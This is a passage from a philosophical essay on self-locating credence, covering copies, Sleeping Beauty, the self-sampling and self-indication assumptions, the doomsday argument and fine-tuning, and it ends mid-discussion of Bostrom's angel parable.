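Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that rationality requires us to give each copy equal credence. She first distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's place in the world. If you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is *superficially* self-locating. You woke at only one time this morning, and the other possible times belong to other possible worlds, in which you slept for longer or shorter. A biological process determined which world is actual, and your credences should reflect what you know about that process. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is *purely* self-locating, because both possibilities belong to the same world. There are facts about how each man came to be in his base, but no process put "me" into one man rather than the other.

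One of her examples shows how easily pure uncertainty can become superficial. Experimenters make two copies of a woman and destroy the original, then dye one copy's hair blue in the left-hand room and the other's green in the right-hand room. Before they see their hair, the copies are purely uncertain about its colour. But suppose one of the dyes stings, and the copies don't know which. The copy whose eyes are sore can then ask whether "the copy with sore eyes" has blue hair. The copy's uncertainty is now superficial, because an onlooker could ask the same thing, and it is an ordinary question about which dye stings.

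For pure cases, Adlam argues that betting can't show which credences are right. In one example, experimenters make five copies of you and give them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies in comas for a year and feed each in proportion to its number, so the copies end up with very different masses. Each wakes and bets on its number before it can tell how heavy it is. If the aim is for as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, which wins for two of the five. But someone who cares more about the heavier copies would want them all to bet on 10, which wins for only one copy but more than half of the total mass. Caring more about heavier copies is odd, but no rule of rationality forbids it. In Adlam's view, a bettor's credences in a pure case just express how much the bettor cares about each copy.

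This directly challenges the argument from correct predictions, because the fraction of observers who are right gives every observer equal weight. Adlam accepts that we can aim for true beliefs as well as winnings, but says we still have to decide whose true beliefs to count.

The philosopher David Builes gives two arguments for the even split that don't involve betting. The first is that none of the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis over another, such as simplicity, could favour being one copy over another. Adlam replies that equal credence is appropriate when the available reasons balance, as they do for a fair die because of the way people throw it. In the case of copies, she argues, there could be no reasons of any kind, so nothing fixes the credences. Builes's second argument is that if you favour being the first copy, your twin in the same subjective state will also favour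 being the first copy, so the two of you are bound to disagree about who is who. Adlam replies that this shows a mistake only if there was a uniquely correct answer to begin with.

Azhar and colleagues think this sort of freedom would be ruinous for science. In a large enough universe, some observers will get almost any result, so a physicist who could assume that we are those observers could make almost any theory fit the data. Adlam answers that we shouldn't use purely self-locating credences to test theories. She admits that this may rule out some arguments about multiverses. Much of science would survive, since laboratory measurements come from a physical process, as do the colours of hats at a conference. Her position seems hardest to accept in simple cases. It implies that one of a thousand identical copies could be 99% sure, for no reason, that it is number 380, and be no less rational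 than a copy that gives each number 0.1%.

### Keeping a belief after the evidence has gone

Elga and Adlam both ask what a copy should think given the evidence it has now. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that what it believed earlier matters too. Suppose you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. On Monday you are confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has all your experiences and apparent memories. Schwarz is willing to grant that your evidence on Friday is neutral about which of the two you are, but still thinks you should stay confident that you are the ordinary person, and that Dr. Evil should stay confident that he is Dr. Evil.

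The main reason is that you have learned nothing unexpected. You knew on Monday that the duplicate would be running by Friday, and you didn't see this as a reason to doubt that you were, and would remain, an ordinary person. Schwarz holds that you shouldn't give up a belief because of news you rightly considered irrelevant to it beforehand. If you do, you can foresee that you will become less accurate, since you will no longer be sure you were ever a child or went to school.

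You would also lose money. On Monday you would pay 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if you once went to school. By the weekend you would think the bet was worth about 50 cents, so you would sell it back for 60.

Schwarz also argues that indifference among copies would make self-deception too easy. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that could be cancer or a harmless cyst, and you arrange for someone to make 100 duplicates of you, all with harmless cysts. If you follow indifference, you will soon be confident that you are a duplicate and your lump is harmless. Dr. Evil's plan to fill his base with brains uses the same trick, and Schwarz's view explains why neither plan should work.

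The view can also favour the less comfortable belief. In another example, aliens duplicate the Earth and everyone on it, and ten years later they turn the people on the original Earth into brains in vats. If you are on the original Earth and know about the plan, Schwarz says you should stay confident that you are on the original Earth after the duplication. You should therefore become confident that you are a brain in a vat when the ten years are up.

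A duplicate will be just as confident as the original. If somebody makes 999 duplicates of you and you all keep believing you are the original, 999 of you are wrong. In arguing about accuracy, Schwarz follows one person through time, while Azhar and colleagues count all the copies at one moment. To prefer Schwarz's argument, we need to know which later copies continue the earlier person. Schwarz assumes that the brain in the vat doesn't continue you, and admits that this isn't obvious. But when a person splits into several equally good successors, Schwarz counts all of them as continuing that person's beliefs.

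### A survivor that doesn't know its number

The three survivors on the list remember different arguments, so they are in different subjective states and Elga's principle doesn't apply to them. A survivor's argument works like the stinging dye. Which copy heard it depends on how the experimenter gave the arguments out, and an onlooker could ask the same question. If the experimenter shuffled the arguments first, the survivor should give 1/3 to being each of 12, 380 and 951, and Adlam can agree. If the shortest arguments went to the lowest numbers and the survivor remembers a very long one, it should lean towards 951. If it has no idea how the experimenter gave them out, Weatherson would recommend a range of probabilities.

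The views differ if the experimenter erases each survivor's memory of its argument and leaves only the conviction that C is true, so that the three survivors really are in the same state. Elga would still say 1/3 each, as would Azhar and colleagues. Weatherson would allow a range, such as 0.2 to 0.6, as long as it treated the three alike. Adlam would allow any division.

Schwarz thinks the right division depends on how the copies came about. If they are all equally good successors of the original mind, nothing it believed earlier favours one copy's number over another's, and 1/3 each seems right. But suppose the original mind carried on as copy 12 and the experimenter built the others to match it. If the original knew this beforehand, it should still be sure that it is copy 12.

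How much this matters for C depends on whether the copies' numbers are related to the arguments they hear. In the original experiment they aren't, so a copy that has not yet heard its argument should expect a 2% chance of being persuaded if C is true, even if it is irrationally certain that it is number 380. Suppose the experimenter gives better arguments to the first 500 copies, so that the chance is 3.5% for them and 0.5% for the rest. A copy that divides its credence evenly still gets 2%. On Adlam's view it could reasonably choose any figure from 0.5% to 3.5%, and the likelihood ratio it calculates after being persuaded would vary with that choice.

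## Does existing favour hypotheses with more copies?

A copy that follows indifference among copies knows how to divide its credence within a world, but it must still decide how much credence to give each world, and some worlds may contain more copies than others. The usual test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. In the copying version, an experimenter scans you while you sleep and tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter makes one copy of you, which wakes in room 1. On tails, the experimenter makes two, which wake in rooms 1 and 2. The rooms look the same from the inside. You know all this, and you wake as one of the copies. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

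*Halfers* answer 1/2, arguing that waking up gives you no new evidence about the toss. *Thirders* answer 1/3, and Elga's main argument for this has two steps. If you learned that the coin had landed tails, you would have no more reason to think you were in room 1 than in room 2. If you learned instead that you were in room 1, your credence in heads should be 1/2, because a copy was going to wake up there either way, and the experimenter might not even have tossed the coin yet. So "heads and room 1", "tails and room 1" and "tails and room 2" are equally likely, and since they are the only possibilities, each has a probability of 1/3.

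Halfers disagree about the second step, and Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, distinguishes two camps. *Lewisian halfers*, who follow David Lewis, treat "I am in room 1" as ordinary evidence. Being in room 1 was certain if the coin landed heads and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed tails, so their credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. *Double halfers* keep their credence at 1/2, so they don't apply Bayes' rule to "I am in room 1". According to Ackermans, most published positions are thirder ones.

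### Two rules for weighing worlds

Two general rules lie behind these answers. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is to reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your *reference class*, the set of observers you count yourself among. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is to weight each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation that it implies. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, sets them out as two ways of adjusting the same prior, which here is the coin's 1/2. For each hypothesis:

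SSA weight = prior × (observers in your situation ÷ observers in your reference class)

SIA weight = prior × observers in your situation

An observer is in your situation if it has the same evidence as you. We divide each weight by the total of the weights to get credences.

| | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, on waking | 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 2/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
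| SIA, on waking | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/3 |
| SSA, after learning "I am in room 1" | 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SIA, after learning "I am in room 1" | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

SSA therefore gives the Lewisian halfer's answers, and SIA gives the thirder's. The gap widens with the number of copies. If tails produces 1,000 copies instead of two, SSA still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, but SIA gives it 1/1,001.

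Some writers use "SIA" for only part of this rule. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) follows Bostrom in treating SIA as an extra step before SSA that multiplies each prior by the size of the reference class. SSA then divides by that size, so the two factors cancel, giving the SIA formula above.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

The SSA calculation counted only the copies in the experiment, but SSA doesn't require this. Neal shows how much the choice of whom to count matters by adding a Prince to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put him to sleep in the same room as Beauty, wake him on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, and make him forget Monday, as they do with Beauty. They still wake Beauty on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails. The table shows what SSA implies for Beauty when she wakes, if the reference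 class consists of wakings.

| Wakings in the reference class | Beauty's share if heads | Beauty's share if tails | Her credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty's only | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Beauty's and the Prince's | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2/5 |
| Theirs and 1,000 wakings of other people | 1 of 1,003 | 2 of 1,004 | just over 1/3 |

SIA gives 1/3 in every row, because adding other people doesn't change how many wakings are like Beauty's.

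Neal also uses the Prince to argue about which row is right. Suppose the Prince wakes up and sees that Beauty is awake. This was certain if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads, since she would then be asleep on Tuesday. His credence in heads should therefore be 1/3. Beauty can talk to him, and neither knows anything that the other doesn't, but if she counts only her own wakings she will insist on 1/2. Neal concludes that the narrowest reference class, the only one in the table that supports the halfer, is untenable.

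With a very wide reference class, SSA and SIA usually agree, because a few extra copies hardly change the total number of observers. They disagree when the coin toss greatly affects that total. Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, defends 1/3 in ordinary cases but says that Beauty should assign heads probability 1/2 if she knows that she is the only rational being in the universe and that tails would double the length of her conscious life. In his view, getting 1/3 even there would require priors that implausibly favoured more populous worlds.

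In an example from Carlsmith, God tosses a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. You find that you are human. If the reference class contains only humans, SSA gives heads 1/2. If it includes chimpanzees, you had a 1/10 chance of being human on heads and were certain to be human on tails, so SSA gives heads 1/11. Under SSA, your credence about the coin therefore depends on whether chimpanzees are enough like you to count, which is odd. SIA gives heads 1/11 either way.

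A related problem matters more for filtered copies. Carlsmith objects that under SSA, your credences can depend on whether somebody you know you are not was killed or never created. In the copying experiment, a copy that learns it is in room 1 gives heads a probability of 2/3. Now suppose that if the coin lands heads, the experimenter also makes a copy in room 2 but deletes it before anybody learns their room number. If the deleted copy belongs to the reference class, there are two observers whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the copy in room 1 should give heads 1/2, even though its own history is the same in both experiments.

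### The doomsday argument

SSA's most famous consequence is that humanity is more likely to die out early than the ordinary evidence suggests. Neal works through the argument with two possibilities. Humanity either dies out fairly soon, after 100 billion people have lived, or colonises the galaxy, in which case 100 trillion people will have lived by the end. Suppose the ordinary evidence makes these equally likely, and you are about the 60 billionth human. If you are a random member of the class of all humans, your chance of having that birth rank is 1 in 100 billion if humanity dies out soon and 1 in 100 trillion if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favour of early extinction, so your credence that humanity will colonise the galaxy should fall from 50% to about 0.1%.

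This is the *doomsday argument*, and Carter and Leslie both accept it. SIA blocks it because each hypothesis implies exactly one person with your birth rank, so both get the same weight and your credence stays at 50%.

A copy in room 1 is in the same position as an early human. If tails means 1,000 copies, then under SSA the copy should be 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, sure of heads once it learns its room number. The experimenter could even wake this copy before tossing the coin, and it would then be almost certain that a fair coin was going to land heads. Carlsmith counts this among SSA's worst results. In another, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you firmly intend to create a vast number of observers unless it swerves. Under SSA you should expect it to swerve, since otherwise you would be one of the very few early observers in a crowded world.

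Neal thinks the doomsday argument is absurd, mainly because it depends on who counts as human, such as whether we include earlier species of *Homo* or descendants with computers in their brains. The argument would also make archaeology strangely relevant. If we discovered that another 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, your birth rank would rise to 160 billion. The smaller possible total would have to rise too, say to 200 billion, and the odds against colonising the galaxy would fall from 1,000:1 to 500:1.

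The argument also applies to ranks that have nothing to do with time. Neal imagines a Himalayan village of 100 people who learn that theirs is the highest settlement in the world. If they initially thought the world's population was equally likely to be a few million or a few billion, then under SSA they should now think a few million is about 1,000 times more likely, because a random person is less likely to be among the highest 100 in a larger population. This seems an unreasonable way to estimate the world's population.

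Bostrom responds by making the reference class more flexible. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, he applies SSA to *observer-moments*, short stretches of an observer's life. His example uses beard colours, but we will use room numbers. Suppose each copy spends an hour without knowing its room and then an hour knowing it, and count each hour as one observer-moment. On heads, there are two observer-moments, and in one of them the copy knows it is in room 1. On tails, there are four, and again this is true of one. If all these moments are in one reference class, the weights before multiplying by the prior are 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, which gives a credence in heads of 2/3, as before. But a copy that knows its room has different evidence from one that doesn't. If we put the moments in which a copy knows it is in room 1 in a class of their own, both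 weights are 1 and the credence in heads is 1/2.

This avoids the doomsday argument, and Bostrom thinks it reasonable for observers in such different states to use different classes. But a copy with a credence of 1/2 in heads then keeps it after learning something that was more probable if the coin landed heads. Neal finds this failure to update unjustified, and the Prince's disagreement with Beauty also counts against such narrow classes. Bostrom also compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which people can reasonably do in different ways. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas deciding who counts as "one of us" is at most an ethical judgement and shouldn't affect what we believe about the fate of the galaxy.

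### The presumptuous philosopher

The best argument for accepting SSA despite its problems is that SIA can make evidence almost irrelevant. In Bostrom's *presumptuous philosopher* thought experiment, physicists have two theories that the ordinary evidence makes equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species, and the other implies about ten. Before anyone does an experiment to decide between them, an advocate of SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely.

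The physicists do the experiment anyway and get a result that is a million times more probable on the theory with ten species. The philosopher's odds on the other theory fall from a trillion to one to a million to one. As Neal says, the philosopher would attribute almost any such result to fraud, incompetence or bad luck, which are all much more common than one in a trillion. Bostrom and several other philosophers consider this a decisive objection to SIA.

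Neal thinks the answer depends on why one theory has more observers. Two theories could differ in how densely observers are spread through a universe of a given size. For example, on a theory that the physicist L. S. Marochnik published in 1983, planets like Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose that region is 5% of the galaxy, and that on a rival theory such planets can form anywhere. SIA favours the rival by 20 to 1, because the rival implies 20 times as many observers. Astronomers then find that the Sun is inside the narrow region, which was certain on Marochnik's theory and had a 5% chance on the rival. This finding multiplies the odds on Marochnik's theory by 20, which makes them even. Even odds seem right, since both theories allow an Earth to form where ours did. SSA starts with even odds, so the same finding moves them to 20 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory.

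If the theories instead disagree about the size of the universe, Neal thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion from the thought experiment. This is perhaps too lenient towards SIA, since a trillion-to-one preference for a bigger universe is what people find presumptuous.

Carlsmith prefers SIA and says we should consider accepting the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. One reason is that SSA is presumptuous too. It can justify just as much confidence about scientific questions, as the doomsday argument shows, and it strongly favours solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only observer. It also needs a reference class, and nobody has explained how to choose one. SIA avoids these problems and gives 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

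Carlsmith admits that SIA has other problems. It breaks down when there could be infinitely many observers, perhaps more badly than SSA does, because any theory with infinitely many observers in your situation gets infinite weight and the formula can't compare two such theories. It also implies that Beauty learns something about the coin by waking up, although she already knew she would wake up. Both SIA and SSA can lead people to act against a policy they would have committed to beforehand, which Carlsmith would deal with in decision theory. A better rule than either may exist, but Carlsmith expects it to keep SIA's answer to Sleeping Beauty, and suspects that SIA's good and bad results are hard to separate.

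### When SIA is just Bayes' rule

SIA seems much less strange when nobody could have a duplicate. Neal gives the example of a sailor who visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have one child, with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he hasn't read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling or which city the book lists first. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having his child if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails. Your credence in heads should therefore be 1/3, and your mother, who knows who she is, should agree.

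This is the thirder's answer, though no one in the story has lost a memory or been copied. SIA agrees with Bayes' rule whenever a world can contain at most one observer in your situation. The number of such observers is then 0 or 1, so its average under a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis gives to your being there with your evidence. That probability is the likelihood, and SIA multiplies it by the prior, as Bayes' rule does.

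SIA also doesn't favour large populations as such. Suppose there are a billion planets, of which one in 1,000 has water. On theory A, life has a 1% chance of arising on any planet. On theory B, it has a 50% chance of arising on a planet with water and never arises on a dry one. Theory A therefore implies about 10 million inhabited planets, and theory B about 500,000. But we know that our planet has water, as do only about 10,000 of the inhabited planets on theory A and all of those on theory B. SIA therefore favours B by 50 to 1, even though B implies fewer inhabited planets overall.

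What you should infer from someone's existence still depends on how you learned of it. If you go to Amsterdam, one of the two ports, and find a child of the sailor's there, your credence in heads should be 1/3. But if someone else searches both ports and brings you one child, chosen at random if there are two, and that child is from Amsterdam, your credence should stay at 1/2. The chance that the child would be from Amsterdam was 1/2 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

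### Conditioning on everything except who you are

Neal wants to get SIA's good results without talking about "me" or reference classes. This looks difficult, because ordinary reasoning seems to need the first person. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, give the example of 21 friends who have booked every room in a 21-room hotel. You are one of them, and you can't remember whether the brochure said that 20 of the rooms are red or only one. You pick a room at random, and it is red. Surely you should become more confident that 20 rooms are red, because "I am in a red room" was 20 times more probable if they are. "Someone is in a red room" doesn't support that conclusion, because it would have been true in either hotel.

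Neal's method, *full non-indexical conditioning*, is to condition on everything you know except which individual you are. The evidence is then that someone with your exact memories, opinions and slight headache is in a red room, not just that someone is in a red room. Such a person is about 20 times as likely to exist if there are 20 red rooms than if there is one.

In the copying experiment, small things will differ between the rooms, such as the path of a fly on the wall. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having exactly your experiences. If the coin landed heads, the chance that some copy has them is 0.001. If it landed tails, there are two copies, so the chance is 1 − 0.999² = 0.001999. Under full non-indexical conditioning, your credence in heads should therefore be 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.001999), or 33.3%. This method agrees with SIA as long as two observers are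 very unlikely to have exactly the same experiences, because doubling the number of observers then almost exactly doubles the chance that someone has yours.

They disagree about perfect duplicates. If the two copies on tails are certain to have identical experiences, the second adds nothing to the chance that someone has yours, and the method gives heads 1/2. Neal considers this assumption far-fetched for Beauty, whose pulse and blood sugar would vary from one day to the next. But identical experiences are much easier to arrange for two copies of a program with the same inputs.

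A large enough universe causes the same problem. Dorr and Arntzenius describe two theories of a vast universe that disagree about a physical constant. Of the people who measure the constant, 1 in 20 get 34.31 if the first theory is true, but only 1 in 1,000 do if the second is. Getting 34.31 yourself seems to favour the first theory by 50 to 1. But if the universe is so big that somebody with all your memories almost certainly gets 34.31 on either theory, full non-indexical conditioning gives a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the measurement doesn't help you choose between the theories. Neal proposes ignoring such universes, and estimates that ours would have to be about 10^30,000,000,000 times bigger than the part we can see before your memories were likely to occur twice. Dorr and Arntzenius think it patently unreasonable to ignore a possibility just because the method can't handle it.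 SIA avoids this problem because it counts how many observers get each result.

### An argument from large numbers

Indifference among copies can also lead to SIA's answer without assuming SIA. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, imagine an experimenter who makes many copies of a woman called Freya, say 1,000, and puts each in her own laboratory with a fair coin. If a laboratory's coin lands tails, the experimenter duplicates the Freya in it. (We have swapped heads and tails to match our example.) About 500 Freyas will wake up after heads and about 1,000 after tails. These totals are almost certain, so the number of Freyas hardly differs between possible worlds. By indifference among copies, each Freya should give heads a credence of about 1/3.

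Suppose that each Freya learns the number of her laboratory just before the tosses. The laboratories are all alike, so this shouldn't change what she expects to see. But a Freya who knows that she is in laboratory 17 faces one coin that may duplicate her, and the other 999 laboratories are irrelevant. She should therefore give heads 1/3 in the original experiment with a single coin. By the same reasoning, the credence for each outcome should in general be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of copies it produces.

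Jones and Müller also show that this reasoning can make two people with the same information disagree. Each laboratory contains a copy of another person, Wigner, whom the experimenter never duplicates. Wigner has the same information as Freya and assigns heads a probability of 1/2. If tails produces M Freyas, her credence in heads is 1/(M + 1), so if M is large, she is almost certain of tails. They conclude that three principles can't all hold: indifference among copies, the claim that irrelevant news changes nothing, and the principle that you can adopt the confident prediction of someone who has the same theory and knowledge as you.

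The disagreement may be less alarming than it sounds, because it disappears if Wigner meets only one Freya, chosen at random if there are two. On heads she was certain to meet him, and on tails she had only a 1/2 chance. The meeting is therefore evidence for heads and raises her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2. Wigner was bound to meet a Freya either way, so his credence stays at 1/2.

### When waking up is not guaranteed

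So far, every copy has woken up. White (2006), in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, adds something very like a filter. Instead of waking Beauty directly, the researchers switch on a device that has a chance *c* of waking her. They use it once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. With *c* = 1 this is the original problem, but if *c* is lower she may sleep through the whole experiment. Even a halfer must then agree that she learns something when she wakes up, because she was more likely to wake if the device ran twice.

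White argues that she should condition on the fact that she wakes at least once. On heads, this has a probability of *c*. On tails, the device fails both times with a probability of (1 − *c*)², so she wakes at least once with a probability of 1 − (1 − *c*)² = 2*c* − *c*². Since the coin is fair:

credence in heads = *c* ÷ (*c* + 2*c* − *c*²) = 1 ÷ (3 − *c*)

This gives the halfer's 1/2 when *c* is 1, 40% when *c* is 0.5, and 34.5% when *c* is 0.1. The result approaches the thirder's 1/3 as *c* approaches 0.

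Elga's argument gives a credence of 1/3 in heads whatever *c* is. If Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are still equally likely, since the device had the same chance of waking her on each day. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should still be 1/2, since the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. White thinks her credence must depend on *c*, because the fact that she woke at least once is stronger evidence for tails when *c* is small.

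He gives a more extreme example in which *c* is 0.1 and the researchers use the device on 25 days if the coin lands tails. Beauty then has a 10% chance of waking at least once on heads and a 93% chance on tails. On waking, the halfer's credence in heads falls from 50% to about 10%. The thirder's is 1/26, or about 4%, exactly as it would be if the device never failed. The example also shows that the halfer's and thirder's credences can differ substantially even when *c* is low. They are close only if Beauty is unlikely to wake more than once even on tails.

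Dorr replies that the halfer's method leads to 1/3 even when the device never fails. In his example, Beauty's room has a skylight, and each day's weather is equally likely to be in any of *n* states. When she wakes up and sees rain, she learns that she wakes at least once while it is raining, which is more probable if she wakes twice. By White's reasoning, her credence in heads should be *n* ÷ (3*n* − 1), which is the earlier formula with 1/*n* in place of *c*. Any real waking has so many incidental details that *n* is enormous, so a halfer who reasons this way should say almost exactly 1/3 in any realistic version of Sleeping Beauty.

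A halfer could accept this but keep 1/2 for wakings that are identical in every detail. Dorr then imagines Beauty waking with her eyes shut and no other sensations, knowing she will soon open them and see the weather. On this view, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 while her eyes are shut. But she knows that whatever she sees will lower this to about 1/3, so it seems absurd to wait until she has looked to lower it. The example also counts against full non-indexical conditioning, which gives the same two answers.

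In *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (2007), Horgan disputes White's choice of evidence, arguing that Beauty learns that the researchers have woken her *today*, not just that she wakes at least once. The running case has the same two candidates for the evidence, "at least one argument persuaded its hearer" and "my argument persuaded me". In Horgan's calculation, Beauty first sets aside the fact that she is awake and gives 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. The device wakes her with chance *c* in three of these and never on Tuesday after heads. The three remaining possibilities each get a weight of *c*/4, so the *c* cancels and each has a probability of 1/3. Horgan concedes that White's problem is serious for thirders such as Elga, who say that Beauty gets no new information.

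Joel Pust objects to the first step, arguing that Beauty can't give 1/4 to "the coin landed heads and today is Tuesday" because if that were true, she would be asleep and have no credences. Horgan, in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, answers that the 1/4 measures how far part of her information supports the statement, and that it doesn't matter whether she could ever be in that position. Horgan and Mahtani (2013), in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, give another argument for 1/3, intended to avoid this objection.

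Ackermans gets around this by supposing that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands, and can reason while dreaming. The dream gives her no evidence about the coin, so by the Lewisian halfer's own principles her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. If the researchers then wake her, she can rule this out, and her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she also thought the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, it falls to exactly 1/3. A halfer can still object that letting Beauty reason in her sleep changes the original problem. The copies in the running case don't need to dream, because each is awake before it hears its argument and can assign a credence to being one of the copies the experimenter will delete.

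## What does survival show about the number of copies and the severity of the filter?

A copy that is awake before its test may not know how many other copies are being tested. Suppose the experimenter tosses a fair coin and makes one copy if it lands heads and 100 if tails. Each copy has a 1% chance of surviving the test, independently of the others. You wake up as a copy, take the test and survive, but you don't know how the coin landed or whether any other copy survived. Should your survival make you more confident that there were 100 copies?

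If each copy independently has a 1% chance of surviving, the evidence "this copy survived" doesn't favour 100 copies over one, because its probability is 1% either way. The evidence "some copy survived" does favour 100 copies, by a likelihood ratio of about 63 to 1. Its probability is 1% with one copy and 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, with 100.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) can give either answer, depending on the reference class. If the class includes every copy the experimenter made, the expected share that survives is 1% on both hypotheses. If it includes only survivors, everyone in it is in your situation, so only the probability that anyone survives matters. The self-indication assumption (SIA) compares the expected numbers of survivors, which are 0.01 and 1.

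| Evidence or rule | One copy made | 100 copies made | Ratio in favour of 100 | Credence in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This copy survived" | 1% | 1% | 1:1 | 50% |
| "Some copy survived" | 1% | 63.4% | 63:1 | 98% |
| SSA, counting all copies | 1% | 1% | 1:1 | 50% |
| SSA, counting only survivors | 1% | 63.4% | 63:1 | 98% |
| SIA | 0.01 survivors | 1 survivor | 100:1 | 99% |

A copy that uses SIA should already have odds of 100 to 1 in favor of tails when it wakes up, since tails makes 100 times as many copies. Surviving the test doesn't change those odds, because passing was equally unlikely on heads and on tails.

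The 63:1 odds are hard to justify for a copy that was awake before the test. If it counts all the copies, it starts at even odds. If it then drops the rejected copies from its reference class, its credence in 100 copies jumps from 50% to 98%, even though what it learned was equally probable on both hypotheses. But if the test is a check on stored data, and the experimenter never wakes the copies that fail, the survivors are the only copies that were ever observers. SSA then gives 63:1 without excluding any observers from the reference class. So whether the rejected copies were ever observers matters under SSA but not under SIA.

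### The inverse gambler's fallacy

Philosophers have argued about these ratios mainly when discussing *fine-tuning*, the apparent fact that life could not exist if certain physical quantities were even slightly different. For example, if the early universe had expanded a little faster, no galaxies would have formed, and if it had expanded a little more slowly, it would soon have collapsed. Perhaps there is a *multiverse*, a large collection of universes in which these quantities vary, and we naturally find ourselves in one of the few that allow life.

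Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that anyone who treats fine-tuning as evidence for a long series of universes commits the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. In this fallacy, a gambler walks into a room just as someone rolls two dice, sees a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. This is a mistake because the roll had a 1/36 chance of being a double six however many rolls came before it.

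Bostrom discusses the argument in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Leslie and two other philosophers independently replied that Hacking's gambler could have seen any result, whereas nobody could have seen a universe without life. The comparison is closer if the gambler has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. The chance of getting in is then 1/36 if there is only one roll and 64% if there are up to 36. Getting in is therefore evidence for up to 36 rolls over a single roll, with a likelihood ratio of about 23.

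But the gambler who waits for any double six benefits from every roll. Suppose instead that each pair of dice has its own gambler, who can enter only if that pair shows a double six. A gambler who gets in had a 1/36 chance however many pairs there were, and so learns nothing about the number of pairs. A copy that takes one test of its own is more like this second gambler than the first.

White's version of the objection is that we know *this* universe allows life, not just that some universe does. Other universes may make it more likely that life exists somewhere, but they don't affect the chance that it exists here. We also can't set aside the specific fact and reason from the weaker one, as an example from Hacking shows. John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane is raging in the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that he drowned in Lake Ontario or the Gulf of Mexico.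 A hurricane might be the best explanation of that weaker fact, but it isn't why he died.

Bostrom replies that White's position has an odd consequence. Once we know that some universe allows life, learning that this universe is ours should lower our confidence in a multiverse, while learning that it was a different one would have raised our confidence. Bostrom sees nothing special about our universe that could justify this, since we couldn't have been in it unless it allowed life. This reply is weaker for copies, because you were this copy before you took the test and could have singled yourself out even if you were about to fail.

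Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, find a different gap in White's argument. They accept that we should use our most specific evidence, but deny that our starting credence that this universe has life must equal the objective chance that it does. The two can differ because of how we introduce a name. To adapt one of their examples, suppose there are 100 copies, and let "Ace" name the lowest-numbered survivor, or copy 1 if nobody survives. Whichever copy Ace is, its chance of surviving was 1%, but you should be 63% confident that Ace survived. "This universe" may be a little like "Ace", because only inhabitants of a universe with life can introduce the name, whereas you could have called yourself "this copy" before the test.

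### The angel's messengers

Bostrom uses a parable to argue that we need to model how our evidence reached us. An angel thinks it equally likely that God made one universe or many. A messenger then reports that a particular universe, alpha, exists. If the messenger went to look at any universe and happened to see alpha, the report is no evidence for a multiverse, since the messenger would have found some universe either way. But if the messenger set out to check whether God had made alpha in particular, the report supports a multiverse, because alpha was more likely to exist if God made many universes than if God made only one.

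Bostrom thinks a messenger who looks for a universe with observers in it is a better model of our situation than the second messenger, because we didn't pick alpha from a list of possible universes and then discover that it existed. If God made sure that there would be a universe with observers, the angel learns nothing about the number of universes when the messenger finds one. If God left life to chance, the messenger was more likely to succeed with many universes to search, so the report is evidence for a multiverse.

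We can get all the ratios in the table by imagining that we send messengers to the copying laboratory. Suppose the laboratory has 100 numbered slots. The experimenter fills all of them if the coin lands tails, but only one, chosen at random, if it lands heads.

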